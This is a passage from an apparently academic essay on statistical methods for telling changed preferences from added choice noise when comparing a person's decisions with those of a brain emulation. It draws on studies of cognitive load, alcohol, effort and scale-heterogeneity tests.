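Some noise can remain even when a better model is fitted. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, studied 1,392 people choosing between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. People choose more erratically when they have six choices left than when they have one, which may help them learn which machine is better. To find out whether a hidden rule explained this, the researchers trained several kinds of neural network to predict the choices. The networks fitted much better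 than the standard model, with a pseudo-R² of 0.31 to 0.39 against 0.22. But their accuracy in predicting first choices was still 6.0 percentage points lower when people had six choices left than when they had one, almost the same as the 6.1-point gap for the standard model fitted to each person.

The networks had therefore found structure that the standard model missed, but that structure did not account for the extra variability. The networks could use only what the experiment had recorded, so the effect of a passing thought or a memory from outside the task would still have looked random.

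### Checking an emulation for a new rule

Nobody has run these tests on an emulation, so the consequence for emulations is an inference. If an emulation adopts a new, orderly rule of choice, its makers may mistake this for degraded thinking and look for faults in time steps or numerical precision. Four checks would make this error less likely.

One check is to fit several families of utility functions to both the person's choices and the emulation's. Halevy and colleagues compared two common utility curves for money within the disappointment-aversion model. With the first, aversion to a gamble doesn't depend on wealth, and with the second, it falls as wealth rises. The second fitted better for 71% of the Vancouver students and 81% of the Berkeley participants, but the first was better for a sizeable minority. If the emulation looks noisier than the person under every plausible family, extra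 noise is a more credible explanation. If it looks noisier under only one, that family is probably at fault.

Adding model families is risky because a sufficiently flexible one could fit almost any record of choices. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) measures this flexibility by fitting models of risk preference to both real and simulated valuations. If a family also fits a wide range of simulated data, its good fit to the emulation's choices is little evidence of the emulation's motives.

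The makers should also look for patterns in the residuals, the differences between the actual choices and the fitted probabilities. In the opening example, the emulation gives more often than predicted at b = 12 and 16 and less often at 4, 8 and 20. Random errors around a correct formula would not produce such large blocks of deviations in the same direction. Repeated questions give an even clearer warning, because under the fitted probabilities two answers to the same offer should disagree 44% of the time on average, but the emulation's answers never do.

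*Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) describes a pattern of this kind. In the study, 34 people with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy people chose repeatedly between two buttons that sometimes delivered snacks. Standard learning models assume that a reward makes people more likely to press the same button again, but in the healthy and depressed groups it made them more likely to switch. Many patients, especially in the bipolar group, also alternated regularly, following a short run on one button with an equally short run on the other. A neural network reproduced this alternation, which the standard models missed.

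Another check is to predict held-out choices, meaning choices the analyst did not use in the fit. Holding out a random selection may not be enough, because the makers also need to test the formula on new kinds of offer. If they had fitted the opening example using only offers up to b = 16, the formula would have matched every answer but wrongly predicted that the emulation always gives at b = 20.

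The best new questions are those on which the competing explanations disagree. Halevy and colleagues used such questions to compare two ways of fitting the same model. After each student made 22 budget choices, a computer calculated both fits and constructed nine pairs of options that the two fits ranked in opposite orders. The money-metric fit correctly predicted 54% of the 1,827 resulting choices, and the rival fit, which minimized the distance between actual and predicted purchases, predicted the other 46%. That difference is small, but the same design could separate the explanations much more clearly for an emulation with a strict rule. At b = 30, the fit with w = 0.25 and θ = 0.44 predicts giving 82% of the time, while the rule against large gifts predicts that the emulation never gives. Three refusals in a row would have a probability of about 0.006 under the fitted formula.

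The last check is whether the model fits the baseline and the emulation equally well. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi recommend this check for any comparison between groups. In the study by Dezfouli and colleagues, the neural network's advantage over the best standard model was largest for the two patient groups. An analyst who used only the standard model could easily have concluded that the patients chose more randomly than they did. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis*, a review of similar studies, also warns that high decision noise may mean that patients are following a simple rule the model lacks.

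The makers could compare the two fits on a common scale using a measure called completeness, which is a model's improvement over a naive prediction divided by a flexible algorithm's improvement on the same data. If the utility formula achieves 90% of the possible improvement for the person but only 50% for the emulation, the emulation is following some pattern that the formula leaves out. If both figures are 90% and the emulation's θ is still lower, real noise is more likely. But a flexible algorithm usually needs a lot of data, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that an economic model may look nearly complete only because the algorithm had too little. The makers should therefore use the same number of answers from the person and the emulation, even if the emulation could supply thousands more.

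With budget choices, the emulation's makers can compare the two parts of the misfit directly. A rise in Varian's index would suggest that the emulation had become less consistent. If only the second part rose, the makers should look for a new rule of choice, and for dominated choices, before concluding that the emulation's thinking had deteriorated.

Misspecification can also hide a fault in the emulation. If the person refused to make very large gifts and the emulation lost that scruple, the formula would fit the emulation better than the person. The emulation's θ would be higher than the person's, so the emulation would seem to think more clearly.

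## Whether impaired thinking leaves preference estimates alone

The checks described so far assume that impaired thinking changes the noise term but not the preference parameters. If impairment also changed w or α, an emulation with a fault only in its thinking would seem to have new motives. Researchers can test the assumption on people whose thinking is temporarily worse because they are memorizing something, hurrying, drunk or tired. Even in a well-run experiment, though, nobody knows exactly what a drunk person wants, so a change in the fitted preference could mean either that the model is wrong or that the drink really changed the person's wishes.

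### Choosing while remembering something else

In *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018) report three experiments, one on risky choices, one on choices between earlier and later payments, and one on strategic choices, where the outcome also depends on another player. They varied each participant's mental load with an n-back task, in which people follow a series of items and signal when the current one matches the item n steps earlier. This is demanding because every new item changes what they have to remember.

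Their model lets load change preference and consistency at the same time. Olschewski and Rieskamp, in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (2021), set out a closely related version for gambles. The utility of a gamble is its average payoff plus β times the standard deviation of its payoffs, so a negative β means aversion to risk. With θ as the inverse temperature, the chance of choosing gamble A over gamble B is

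P(A) = Φ(θ(U(A) − U(B)))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. In this hierarchical model, each person has an average β and an average noise level, plus two numbers for how far the manipulation moves them. Both shifts have to be in the model because extra noise can look like boldness, as it can in a price list. Olschewski and Rieskamp give an example in which people take the riskier gamble 40% of the time without time pressure and 45% of the time with it. They may have become less averse to risk or merely less consistent.

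In all three experiments, Olschewski and colleagues found that load mainly reduced consistency and had much less effect on preference, both for the group and for individuals. This is the most direct support for the assumption, because the same people made choices at different levels of load and the model allowed for a change in either preference or consistency. The individual results are not quite independent of the group result, because a hierarchical fit pulls each person's estimated shift towards the group's.

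Time pressure had a similar effect. In the first of two experiments by Olschewski and Rieskamp, 43 current and former students chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds per choice and once with two seconds. Across the two experiments, people took more risks when hurried, but in the fitted model lower consistency accounted for this, and β showed no systematic change.

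Olschewski and Rieskamp also checked whether hurried people switch to simpler rules, such as comparing only the worst outcomes of the two gambles. Slightly more people used such rules when hurried. This matters for an emulation because the switch would appear as noise in a fitted model that leaves those rules out.

### Memory load without inconsistency

Memory load can also impair people's reasoning without changing their consistency. In *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, Drichoutis and Nayga (2018) asked 178 students in Athens to divide points between two equally likely accounts on 60 different budgets. Before each question, the students saw a number for four seconds, and they had to type it in after answering. The number had eight digits for 87 students and one digit for the other 91.

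The long numbers made reasoning harder. Students with eight digits to remember got 39% of multiplication problems right, compared with 56% of the others. But their budget choices were about as consistent:

| Measure | Eight digits | One digit |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication problems solved | 39% | 56% |
| Addition problems solved | 86% | 92% |
| Average CCEI | 0.939 | 0.927 |
| Consistent choices out of 60 (Houtman–Maks) | 51.7 | 52.0 |

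Weak budgets can't explain this, since only two of 50,000 simulated random choosers had a CCEI above 0.95 on 60 budgets. The sample was also fairly large, and given the spread of the scores, the results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.015 in the average CCEI. Drichoutis and Nayga found no effect on risk preferences or on the avoidance of dominated gambles either.

The results may differ partly because the two kinds of load compete with choice to different degrees. An n-back task requires continuous attention, but somebody holding a number in mind can repeat it silently, and the Athens students had no deadline for their budget choices. They recalled the eight-digit number correctly 37% of the time after a budget question and 34% of the time after clicking a button, but only 9% of the time after a multiplication. Dividing a budget therefore seems to have put little strain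 on memory. The students may also have neglected the number to choose well, but they had reason not to, because correct recall paid €9, more than they could expect from even the most generous budget.

The measures also differ in what they can detect. When two options are almost equally good, a small misjudgment can reverse a yes-or-no choice. On a budget line, the same misjudgment moves the chosen point slightly, which may produce no contradiction or only a tiny one. The CCEI hardly registers tiny contradictions, but the Houtman–Maks index counts them in full. When participants had eight digits to remember, that index was lower by only 0.3 choices out of 60, which was not statistically significant, so this difference in sensitivity is probably only part of the explanation. Giving the same people both kinds of question under the same load would be more informative than comparing two studies.

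The students' arithmetic was clearly worse under load, but their consistency scores (CCEI) did not change significantly. A normal CCEI is therefore weak evidence that an emulation's thinking is intact. Consistency did vary with lasting differences in ability, and each additional pattern puzzle a student solved, out of nine, was associated with a CCEI about 0.01 higher.

### Load and the direction of choices

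Other experiments have found that load pushes choices in a particular direction. *Choice under uncertainty and cognitive load* (Dominiak and Duersch, 2024) reviews several in which people avoided risk more when they had something to remember, one in which they avoided it less, and others with no effect. In some of the studies that found more caution, the effect was clear only when one option was a sure amount.

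Ordinary choice noise can explain only some of these shifts. It pushes the share of safe choices towards one half, so it can raise a 40% share to 45% but not a 60% share to 65%. If load makes an existing majority for the sure amount larger, either the fitted preference must change or the analyst must add something else to the model, such as a liking for options that are easy to evaluate. Olschewski and Rieskamp looked for that liking under time pressure and found no systematic sign of it.

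In their own experiment, Dominiak and Duersch gave people no cognitive load, a low load or a high load. Load did not affect the preference for more money over less, or the common preference for known over unknown odds. It changed attitudes to risk and made people less likely to avoid dominated gambles or to treat a two-stage lottery like the equivalent single-stage one. These last two effects were strongest among people who did well on reasoning tests, perhaps because they would have worked out the answers without the load. Since everyone faced each question only once, the experiment can't show whether an individual made more mistakes or wanted something different.

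Cognitive load may also change how much generosity depends on social distance. Strombach (2016) measured how much less people give to more socially distant recipients. Under high load, men distinguished less between close and distant recipients, while women's choices hardly changed. Strombach suggests that men simplified the problem by ignoring social distance. An analyst who fitted a single w to gifts for both friends and strangers could miss this change. The analyst could even find a higher θ under load, because a single w fits better when the chooser treats all recipients alike.

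### Drinkers in bars and in laboratories

Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar*, measured the blood alcohol of people in a bar and tested their choices. Those well above the legal driving limit satisfied GARP about as often as sober people. They also did about as well on the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble.

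A third experiment in the bar measured attitudes to risk. Men's attitudes didn't vary with blood alcohol. Women with little alcohol in their blood were more cautious than men, but women with more alcohol were more tolerant of risk than women with less, and the fitted lines for the two sexes met at nearly twice the driving limit. If alcohol caused this difference, it changed a preference without affecting consistency, which is the opposite of what the method assumes.

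But the drinkers had chosen how much to drink. Women who are more tolerant of risk when sober may drink more, which would produce the same pattern even if alcohol had no effect on anyone. Self-selection also weakens the result on consistency, since people who expect to become confused may stop drinking earlier. Bregu, Deck and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Alcohol Use on Economic Decision Making*, call alcohol's effects on decisions notoriously hard to study because people choose both whether and when to drink.

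The direction of the effect differs between field studies too. Cortés Aguilar, Espín and colleagues (2012) also tested people where they were drinking, and found that higher blood alcohol went with less risk-taking overall. A laboratory experiment, *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol*, found little difference. Participants named selling prices for ten lotteries worth €22 on average, and the three treatment groups asked for €1.64, €0.59 and €1.54 less than that.

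In a field experiment reported in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India for three weeks and paid a randomly chosen group of them to stay sober. The payments reduced daytime drinking but not total drinking. Greater sobriety raised savings by 50% without significantly affecting earnings. Because the payments were assigned at random, self-selection doesn't explain the result, and sobriety seems to have changed what the drivers did with their money. It may have made them more patient or better at resisting temptation, or it may have reduced careless spending. An analyst would need repeated choices from each driver to distinguish these explanations.

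### Sleepiness, stress and tired self-control

Drichoutis and Nayga describe a 2017 sleepiness experiment by Castillo and colleagues, who recruited young adults with a clear preference for mornings or evenings and randomly assigned them to a session at their good or bad time of day. Random assignment avoids the selection problem in the bars. People tested at the bad time reported being sleepier, but their budget choices satisfied GARP just as well. The researchers assumed that sleepiness had impaired people's thinking and didn't test this directly, so the impairment may have been slight.

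In *Does self-control depletion affect risk attitudes?*, Gerhardt, Schildberg-Hörisch and Willrodt (2017) gave people a task that wears down self-control, then measured their attitudes to risk with finely graded lists. The task worked by their own checks, but they found no systematic evidence of the shifts in risk attitude that three theories had predicted.

The doctoral thesis *The (In)Stability of Social Preferences* examines how the body's stress chemicals affect social behavior and choice consistency. It argues that stress changes how people treat each other, so social preferences are less stable than economists suppose, and that this challenges the assumption of consistent choice. But unstable preferences don't necessarily make choices inconsistent. A person could be generous when calm and selfish when stressed, and obey GARP perfectly in each state, so that only the pooled choices would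 be inconsistent. The makers of an emulation should therefore score calm and stressed sessions separately before pooling them. They should also note the person's state when they record the baseline, since someone awaiting a brain scan may well be stressed.

### When noise itself looks like caution

Theories of cognitive imprecision pose a more basic challenge. The economists Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed in 2021 that people perceive amounts of money imprecisely, and that this alone can make them look averse to risk. If so, noise in perception would be a cause of the risk aversion that a choice model estimates.

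Suppose that a chooser who sees the amount x registers a noisy impression m of its logarithm:

m = ln x + e

The error e averages zero and has a standard deviation of ν. The chooser also has a prior, meaning an expectation from experience, that ln x is around μ with a standard deviation of σ. The best estimate combines the two:

estimate of ln x = γm + (1 − γ)μ, with γ = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

The chooser's estimate shrinks toward the typical amount by the same arithmetic as estimates in a hierarchical fit. When ν is zero, γ is 1 and the chooser relies on the impression alone. As ν grows, γ falls, and the estimate depends less on the actual amount and more on the typical one.

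Now let the chooser pick between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p. The chooser has no dislike of risk and takes the gamble whenever p times the estimate of X is above the estimate of C. If the same prior applies to both amounts, μ cancels out, and the chooser is equally likely to pick either option when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/γ)

A person who perceives money exactly but has the curved utility x^α is indifferent at X/C = (1/p)^(1/α). An analyst who fits that formula will therefore get α = γ and report risk aversion that the chooser doesn't have.

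The table shows the probability of choosing a 50% chance of X over a sure 10, with σ = 0.5. Without noise, the chooser would be indifferent at X = 20.

| Noise ν | Fitted α | Indifferent at | X = 20 | X = 30 | X = 40 | X = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 23.8 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.93 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Doubling the noise flattens the response to X and moves the indifference point from 23.8 to 40. A standard fit would show two changes, less reliable choice and greater caution, even though a single fault caused both.

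The giving example has the same form, with w in place of p. For a person with w = 0.5 and a cost of 4, the indifference point would move from 8 to 9.5 at the lower noise level and to 16 at the higher one. The fitted w would fall to 0.42 or 0.25, although the person's concern for the stranger had not changed.

The direction of the shift depends on what the chooser expects. If the chooser expects gains to the stranger to be typically three times the cost, rather than similar to it, the higher noise level lowers the indifference point to 5.3, and the fitted w is 0.75. An emulation that differed from the person only in perceiving numbers less precisely could therefore appear 50% less generous or 50% more generous than the person.

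Choices between losses can test for this. The noisier chooser in the table would rather face an even chance of losing up to 40 than lose 10 for certain, because the large loss also seems closer to a typical amount. If someone becomes more cautious with gains but bolder with losses, that would point towards imprecise perception.

### Evidence for and against imprecision

In *Psychological and cognitive foundations of economics*, Olschewski (2018) compared how people value lotteries with how they estimate numbers, a task that involves no preferences. He found similar distortions in both and concluded that basic cognitive distortions can account for part of what looks like economic preference.

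The load experiments also test the theory. If a memory task makes the perception of amounts noisier, fitted risk aversion should rise as consistency falls. Some of the studies that Dominiak and Duersch review found more caution under load, but Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne found mainly a loss of consistency. Load may disturb the comparison of options more than the perception of amounts. If so, those experiments provide little evidence about an emulation whose perception is faulty.

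Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, doubt that people misperceive clearly stated payoffs of reasonable size, and think people are more likely to be unsure of their own preferences. They also note that the two explanations can predict the same choices. In the example above, if p never changes, a person who perceives amounts exactly but whose 1/α varies from moment to moment would choose just like one who misperceives amounts. Changing p separates the two explanations. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the range of payoffs over which the person wavers becomes 3.3 times as wide on a logarithmic scale if the preference varies, but stays the same if the person misperceives amounts.

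Belzil and Jagelka's results give another reason for doubt. They used 55 lottery choices per student from a Canadian experiment, designed by Claude Montmarquette and Cathleen Johnson, whose data Jagelka had analyzed earlier. The median student had a risk aversion of 0.68, equivalent to α = 0.32, but almost no remaining noise on easy questions. Imprecision alone would produce that α only if ν were about one and a half times σ. With σ = 0.5, a person that imprecise would refuse a quarter of gambles paying twice their indifference amount. A smaller σ would allow steadier choices, but payoffs in a single question could run from $2 to $77, so it seems unlikely that students expected a very narrow range of payoffs. This argument is rough, since the students mostly chose between two risky lotteries rather than a lottery and a sure sum, but it suggests that imprecision can explain only part of their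 caution.

In a related theory, the imprecision is in how people perceive probabilities. This theory predicts less risk aversion when the chance of winning is low and more when it is high. Belzil and Jagelka note that it can't explain the bias they found, because about half of their questions used 50% chances.

### Errors from not trying

Their bias came from a lack of effort. In Jagelka's earlier model, each student picked the less preferred lottery at a constant rate. Belzil and Jagelka replaced that rate with one that depends on whether thinking about the question seems worthwhile:

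P(riskier lottery) = E · Φ((r* − r)/s) + (1 − E)/2

As before, r is the student's average risk aversion, s is its instability and r* is the level at which the two lotteries are equally good. E is the probability that the student makes enough effort to choose the preferred lottery. Otherwise, the student guesses. The effort term is

E = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × benefits − b₂ × costs)

The measure of benefits was the percentage difference between the lotteries' average payoffs. The costs depended on how far through the questions the student was and on which of two designs the question used.

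The simpler design had three lists of ten questions. The chance of the higher prizes rose by ten percentage points in each row, so the pattern was easy to see, and most people found the first and last rows easy. The more complex design had five lists of five questions, in which both the average payoff and the risk rose from row to row. Nearly 90% of students never switched back within a simple list, but two thirds did so within a complex one.

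| Median student | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| Makes enough effort | almost always | about 60% of the time |
| Risk aversion, ignoring effort | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk aversion, with effort in the model | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Ignoring effort therefore raised the estimate on complex questions by about 50%. The bias was largest for students who guessed often and whose real preferences favored the riskier lottery in most rows. As with the slips in price lists, guessing made them look more cautious than they were.

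Including effort in the model also made the students' preferences look more stable. Earlier studies estimated s at about 0.3 to 0.6, but the new estimate for the median student was 0.01. Most of the apparent instability came from combining the two designs as if students took equal care over both. The makers of an emulation could make the same mistake and conclude that its motives are unsettled when it is only guessing at the harder questions.

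The effort estimates also predicted behavior elsewhere. Students whose estimated effort was one standard deviation higher scored 0.12 standard deviations higher on a numeracy test that had no consequences for them, even among students with similar skills and personality. The difference was 0.09 for school grades, which do matter to students. On separate questions with six lotteries each, people with low estimated effort chose less consistently, and the model predicted the direction of the resulting bias.

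Belzil and Jagelka inferred effort from the pattern of mistakes rather than observing it. The term b₀ combines a student's willingness to think with how hard that student finds the questions, so a low E may reflect inability as well as unwillingness. Their measure of benefits is also ambiguous. A large difference in average payoff makes a mistake more costly, but it also makes the better lottery easier to spot. Increasing this difference by one standard deviation made sufficient effort 7% more likely, and some of that increase may have come from easier questions rather than stronger motivation.

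Still, the results support Chavez and colleagues' account, in which an emulation with weakened motives could choose erratically even if its ability to think was intact.

### Varying the stakes and the difficulty

The makers can check for low effort by changing only how much a question is worth. In the Canadian experiment, students received payment for one randomly drawn decision. If a question's chance of being the paid one rises from 1% to 4%, its stakes quadruple, but the numbers on the screen stay the same, so the question is no easier to read. The makers can change the difficulty separately, for example by writing a gain of 12 as 47 − 35.

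The next table applies the effort formula to offers far from the indifference point, where nearly every wrong answer is a guess. For the person, E = Φ(1 + stakes − difficulty), where stakes are 1 or 4 and difficulty is 1 or 2. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Chooser | Easy, low stakes | Easy, high stakes | Hard, low stakes | Hard, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 8% | under 1% | 25% | under 1% |
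| Emulation that cares half as much | 15% | 1% | 35% | 8% |
| Emulation that finds thinking twice as costly | 25% | under 1% | 49% | 8% |
| Emulation that loses 30% of its efforts to a fault | 21% | 15% | 33% | 15% |

At low stakes, all three emulations make more mistakes than the person, and a short test could easily fail to tell them apart. Higher stakes nearly eliminate the first two emulations' mistakes on easy questions. The third emulation still gets 15% wrong, because no reward can repair its fault. Forty easy questions at high stakes would produce about six mistakes from the third emulation and usually none or one from the others.

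The first two causes are harder to separate. Caring less weakens the effect of stakes, and more effortful thinking strengthens the effect of difficulty, so the makers would need several levels of both stakes and difficulty, and many more questions. They could also misread a response to stakes, because under plain softmax, higher stakes make choices more reliable even without extra effort. This happens whether the emulation cares half as much as the person or has twice as much noise in its utilities. A response to stakes therefore shows that incentives can overcome the errors and rules out a fault like the one in the last row as the main cause, but it doesn't prove that the errors began with a lack of interest.

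The test also fails if the emulation doesn't care about the reward. An emulation with no use for money might ignore a fourfold increase and look like one with a fault. The makers could try other rewards, such as more running time or a donation to a cause the person supported. They could also reward correct answers in a task that involves no preference, such as comparing two numbers. An emulation that does better on that task when the reward rises is evidently able to try harder.

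Changing the difficulty also helps with the problem of imprecise perception. If the indifference point moves when the same amounts are written as sums to add up, the fitted preference depends partly on how the emulation reads numbers. If the indifference point stays the same at every level of difficulty and stakes but differs from the person's, a changed preference becomes the more likely explanation. The person would have to answer the same variations before the scan, because most people's indifference points probably move a little too.

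## Comparing the baseline with the emulation

Once the person and the emulation have answered the same questions, the analyst can fit both records together and see which parameters have to differ. The emulation's makers should choose the utility formula, the noise model, the most important parameters and how large a change in each would count before anyone sees the emulation's answers. Otherwise they could keep trying formulas until one made the emulation look faithful.

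### Four models for two records

In the giving example, the person has the parameters w₁ and θ₁, and the emulation has w₂ and θ₂. The four models differ only in what they allow to change:

- Nothing changed: w₁ = w₂ and θ₁ = θ₂.
- Only noise changed: w₁ = w₂, but θ₁ and θ₂ may differ.
- Only preferences changed: θ₁ = θ₂, but w₁ and w₂ may differ.
- Both changed: all four numbers are free.

The analyst fits each model by maximum likelihood. A model with more free parameters always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so the analyst must check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The usual measure is the likelihood-ratio statistic, twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the simpler model is correct and the larger one has one extra parameter (one degree of freedom), the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

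Suppose the person faced b = 4, 8 and 12 a hundred times each, always at a cost of 4, and gave 12, 50 and 88 times respectively. The noisier emulation from the original example gives 27, 50 and 73 times. The slightly less generous one gives 9, 34 and 73 times. The table shows how much each model improves on the "nothing changed" model.

| Model | Free numbers | Noisier emulation | Less generous emulation |
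|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only noise changed | 3 | 14.6 | 0.6 |
| Only preferences changed | 3 | 1.8 | 13.1 |
| Both changed | 4 | 14.6 | 13.1 |

For the noisier emulation, the "nothing changed" model gives w = 0.5 and a compromise θ of 0.71, with a log-likelihood of −336.0. Letting θ differ gives 1.0 for the person and 0.5 for the emulation, and raises the log-likelihood to −328.7. The test statistic is twice that gain, 14.6, and if nothing had changed, a value at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 8,000 comparisons. Letting w differ as well does not improve the fit, because both records have their indifference point at b = 8.

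With all three offers, the table supports a different model for each emulation. Neither three-number model is a simpler version of the other, so the analyst tests each against "both changed". The counts in this example are the rounded averages that the formulas predict. In real data, the larger models would also fit slightly better by chance.

The 5% threshold is valid only if the answers are independent, but a person's mood on one day can affect all of that day's answers. The analyst can check for this problem by running the same comparison between pairs of the person's own sessions. If the statistic often exceeds 3.84 in those comparisons, the threshold is too low for comparing that person with the emulation.

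Testing many parameters also produces false alarms. With ten independent parameters and no real changes, the chance that at least one crosses the 5% threshold is 40%. Using a 0.5% threshold for each, which requires a statistic of 7.88, lowers that chance to about 5%.

### A test for equal preferences with unequal noise

Researchers in marketing, transport and health face a similar problem when they compare groups of people. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test that many of them still use. It leaves every weight free, including the weight on the chooser's own money. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, describe its two steps:

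1. Fit the two records separately and add their log-likelihoods. Then fit one shared set of weights to both, after multiplying every amount in the second record by a relative scale μ. Try different values of μ and keep the best. If the shared weights fit significantly worse than the separate ones, the preferences differ and the test stops.
2. If they don't, set μ to 1 and fit the shared weights again. If the fit is now significantly worse, the two records have different amounts of noise.

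In the giving example, the first step compares "both changed" with "only noise changed", and the second compares "only noise changed" with "nothing changed". For the noisier emulation, the first statistic is zero and the second is 14.6, with μ at about 0.5. For the less generous emulation, the first statistic is 12.5, so the analyst concludes that preferences differ and skips the second step.

*Taste or Scale?* (2026) tried the test on 1,000 simulated patients and caregivers who had the same preferences but different amounts of noise. The first step found no significant difference in preferences, and the second found a large difference in noise. Both results are correct, but one simulated data set cannot show how often the test gives a wrong result.

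The test cannot show that preferences changed while noise stayed the same, because if every weight may have changed, the analyst has no fixed unit in which to compare the noise. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* shows this limit in a comparison of people in South Africa and Zimbabwe. The first step of the test gave a statistic of 44.47, so the researchers could not test for a difference in noise and modelled the two countries separately.

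To compare noise after preferences have changed, we must assume that at least one preference stayed the same. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which compared Scotland and Sweden, assumed that both countries had the same preferences about the purpose of the research, because a simpler model had found no significant difference between them on that point. But the simpler model had assumed equal noise, so an opposite difference in noise could have hidden a real difference in preference.

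The four-model comparison also makes this kind of assumption, because it fixes the weight on the chooser's own money at one for both the person and the emulation.

The format of the questions can also affect noise. Jin and colleagues asked 230 people in Beijing to choose between travelling by car, taxi, public transport or shared vehicle. Everybody answered three questions in each of four formats. The weights did not differ significantly between formats, but the scale differed considerably, depending on how the questions were generated. In two of the formats, the same way of travelling could appear twice in one question, and people in a pilot study had asked whether this was a mistake. The difference in scale is another reason to give the person and the emulation the same format.

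### What later critics objected to

Some later models went beyond comparing two known groups and tried to estimate how much both noise and preferences varied from person to person within a group. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that this can't work, because choices determine only the product of scale and weight. The split between them depends on the shapes the analyst assumes for the two distributions.

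They illustrate this with 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between faster and cheaper routes. Two of their models fitted almost equally well. One implied that people differed greatly in scale, with a standard deviation of 1.86 in the log of scale. The other put that standard deviation at 0.12, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second model let the weights on time and money be correlated, and this correlation accounted for what the first model had treated as differences in scale.

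Hess and Rose exempt comparisons between known groups, such as the Swait–Louviere test, and this exemption covers comparing a person with an emulation. But they warn that a difference in scale between groups may still reflect differences in preference that the analyst left out. Suppose an emulation has w = 0.3 in half its sessions and w = 0.7 in the others, and θ = 1 in all of them. A single fit to all its answers gives w = 0.45 and θ = 0.70. The emulation would look 30% less precise than the person, although it was equally precise in every session.

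Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, describe scale as the influence of the factors in the model relative to those outside it. On this view, θ could fall because the emulation has started to care about something the formula omits, such as the stranger's name. Hess and Train also show that if scale is the only thing in a model that can make all the weights rise and fall together, any such pattern will show up as variation in scale, whatever caused it.

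As a remedy, Hess and Rose suggest linking scale to something the researcher can measure, or adding a second kind of data that also depends on scale. Response times could be used this way for an emulation, though they can't separate weaker wanting from poorer processing.

### Estimating the size of each change

The tests show whether a change is detectable, but the makers also need to know how large it is. A Bayesian version of the comparison treats the changes as parameters, δ and r, so that the emulation's weight is w₁ + δ and its inverse temperature is θ₁ × r. The analyst chooses priors for δ and r that describe which values were plausible beforehand. The fit combines these priors with the answers to produce a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each value is given the answers.

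Olschewski and colleagues used a similar hierarchical Bayesian model in their memory-load experiments. In the comparison proposed here, the person's record replaces the easier condition and the emulation's record the harder one, but there is no group average to stabilize the estimates.

The next table shows approximate results for the noisier emulation, using priors weak enough to have little influence. If the model is right, each interval contains the true value with 90% probability.

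| Repeats per offer | Change in w | Ratio of θ (emulation to person) | Probability that θ fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 (−0.06 to 0.06) | 0.50 (0.36 to 0.70) | over 99% |
| 20 | 0 (−0.13 to 0.13) | 0.50 (0.23 to 1.07) | 93% |

A stronger prior affects the estimate more when the record is short. Suppose the analyst thought beforehand that θ was 95% likely to change by less than a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. The estimated ratio would be 0.55 with 100 repeats and 0.69 with 20. The makers should publish the result under several priors. If the conclusion changes with the prior, the answers alone are not enough to support it.

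### Why failing to find a change does not show sameness

With 20 repeats per offer and the same proportions, the likelihood-ratio statistic for a change in noise falls from 14.6 to 2.9, below the 5% threshold of 3.84, even though the emulation's θ is still half the person's. (Keeping the proportions exactly the same would require fractions of an answer. Rounding to whole answers gives 3.2, also below the threshold.) A test with 20 repeats per offer would miss a change this large about six times in ten.

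Reporting "no significant change" would be misleading, because the interval in the table includes both a ratio of 1, meaning no change, and a ratio of 0.23, meaning that θ has fallen by more than three quarters. The makers could also raise their emulation's chance of passing by asking fewer questions, which would widen the interval.

The joint test in Jin and colleagues' study showed no significant difference in weights between the formats. But the researchers then estimated each person's willingness to pay for a shared vehicle, and it was about 2.3 yuan higher when the names of the options appeared as column headings. Although the effect was small and the second analysis relied on its own assumptions, the result shows that a joint test of many weights can miss a change in one of them.

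To show that the two values are equivalent, the makers need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will treat as no difference. If the whole interval for the difference lies inside the margin, they can call the values equivalent, even if the interval excludes zero, because any change is too small to count. If the interval lies entirely outside the margin, the change is large enough to count. If it crosses the edge, the result is inconclusive. Using a 90% interval this way amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a fall larger than the margin and one to rule out a rise larger than the margin.

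### Taking the margin from the person

The natural standard is how much the person differs from one session to the next. Suppose the person's 300 answers came from five sessions of 60, and separate fits gave w = 0.43, 0.55, 0.51, 0.47 and 0.54. The standard deviation of these estimates is 0.05. Most of that is sampling error, since 60 answers of this kind measure w with a standard error of about 0.04 even if the preference never moves. The analyst subtracts the variances rather than the standard deviations:

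√(0.05² − 0.041²) ≈ 0.028

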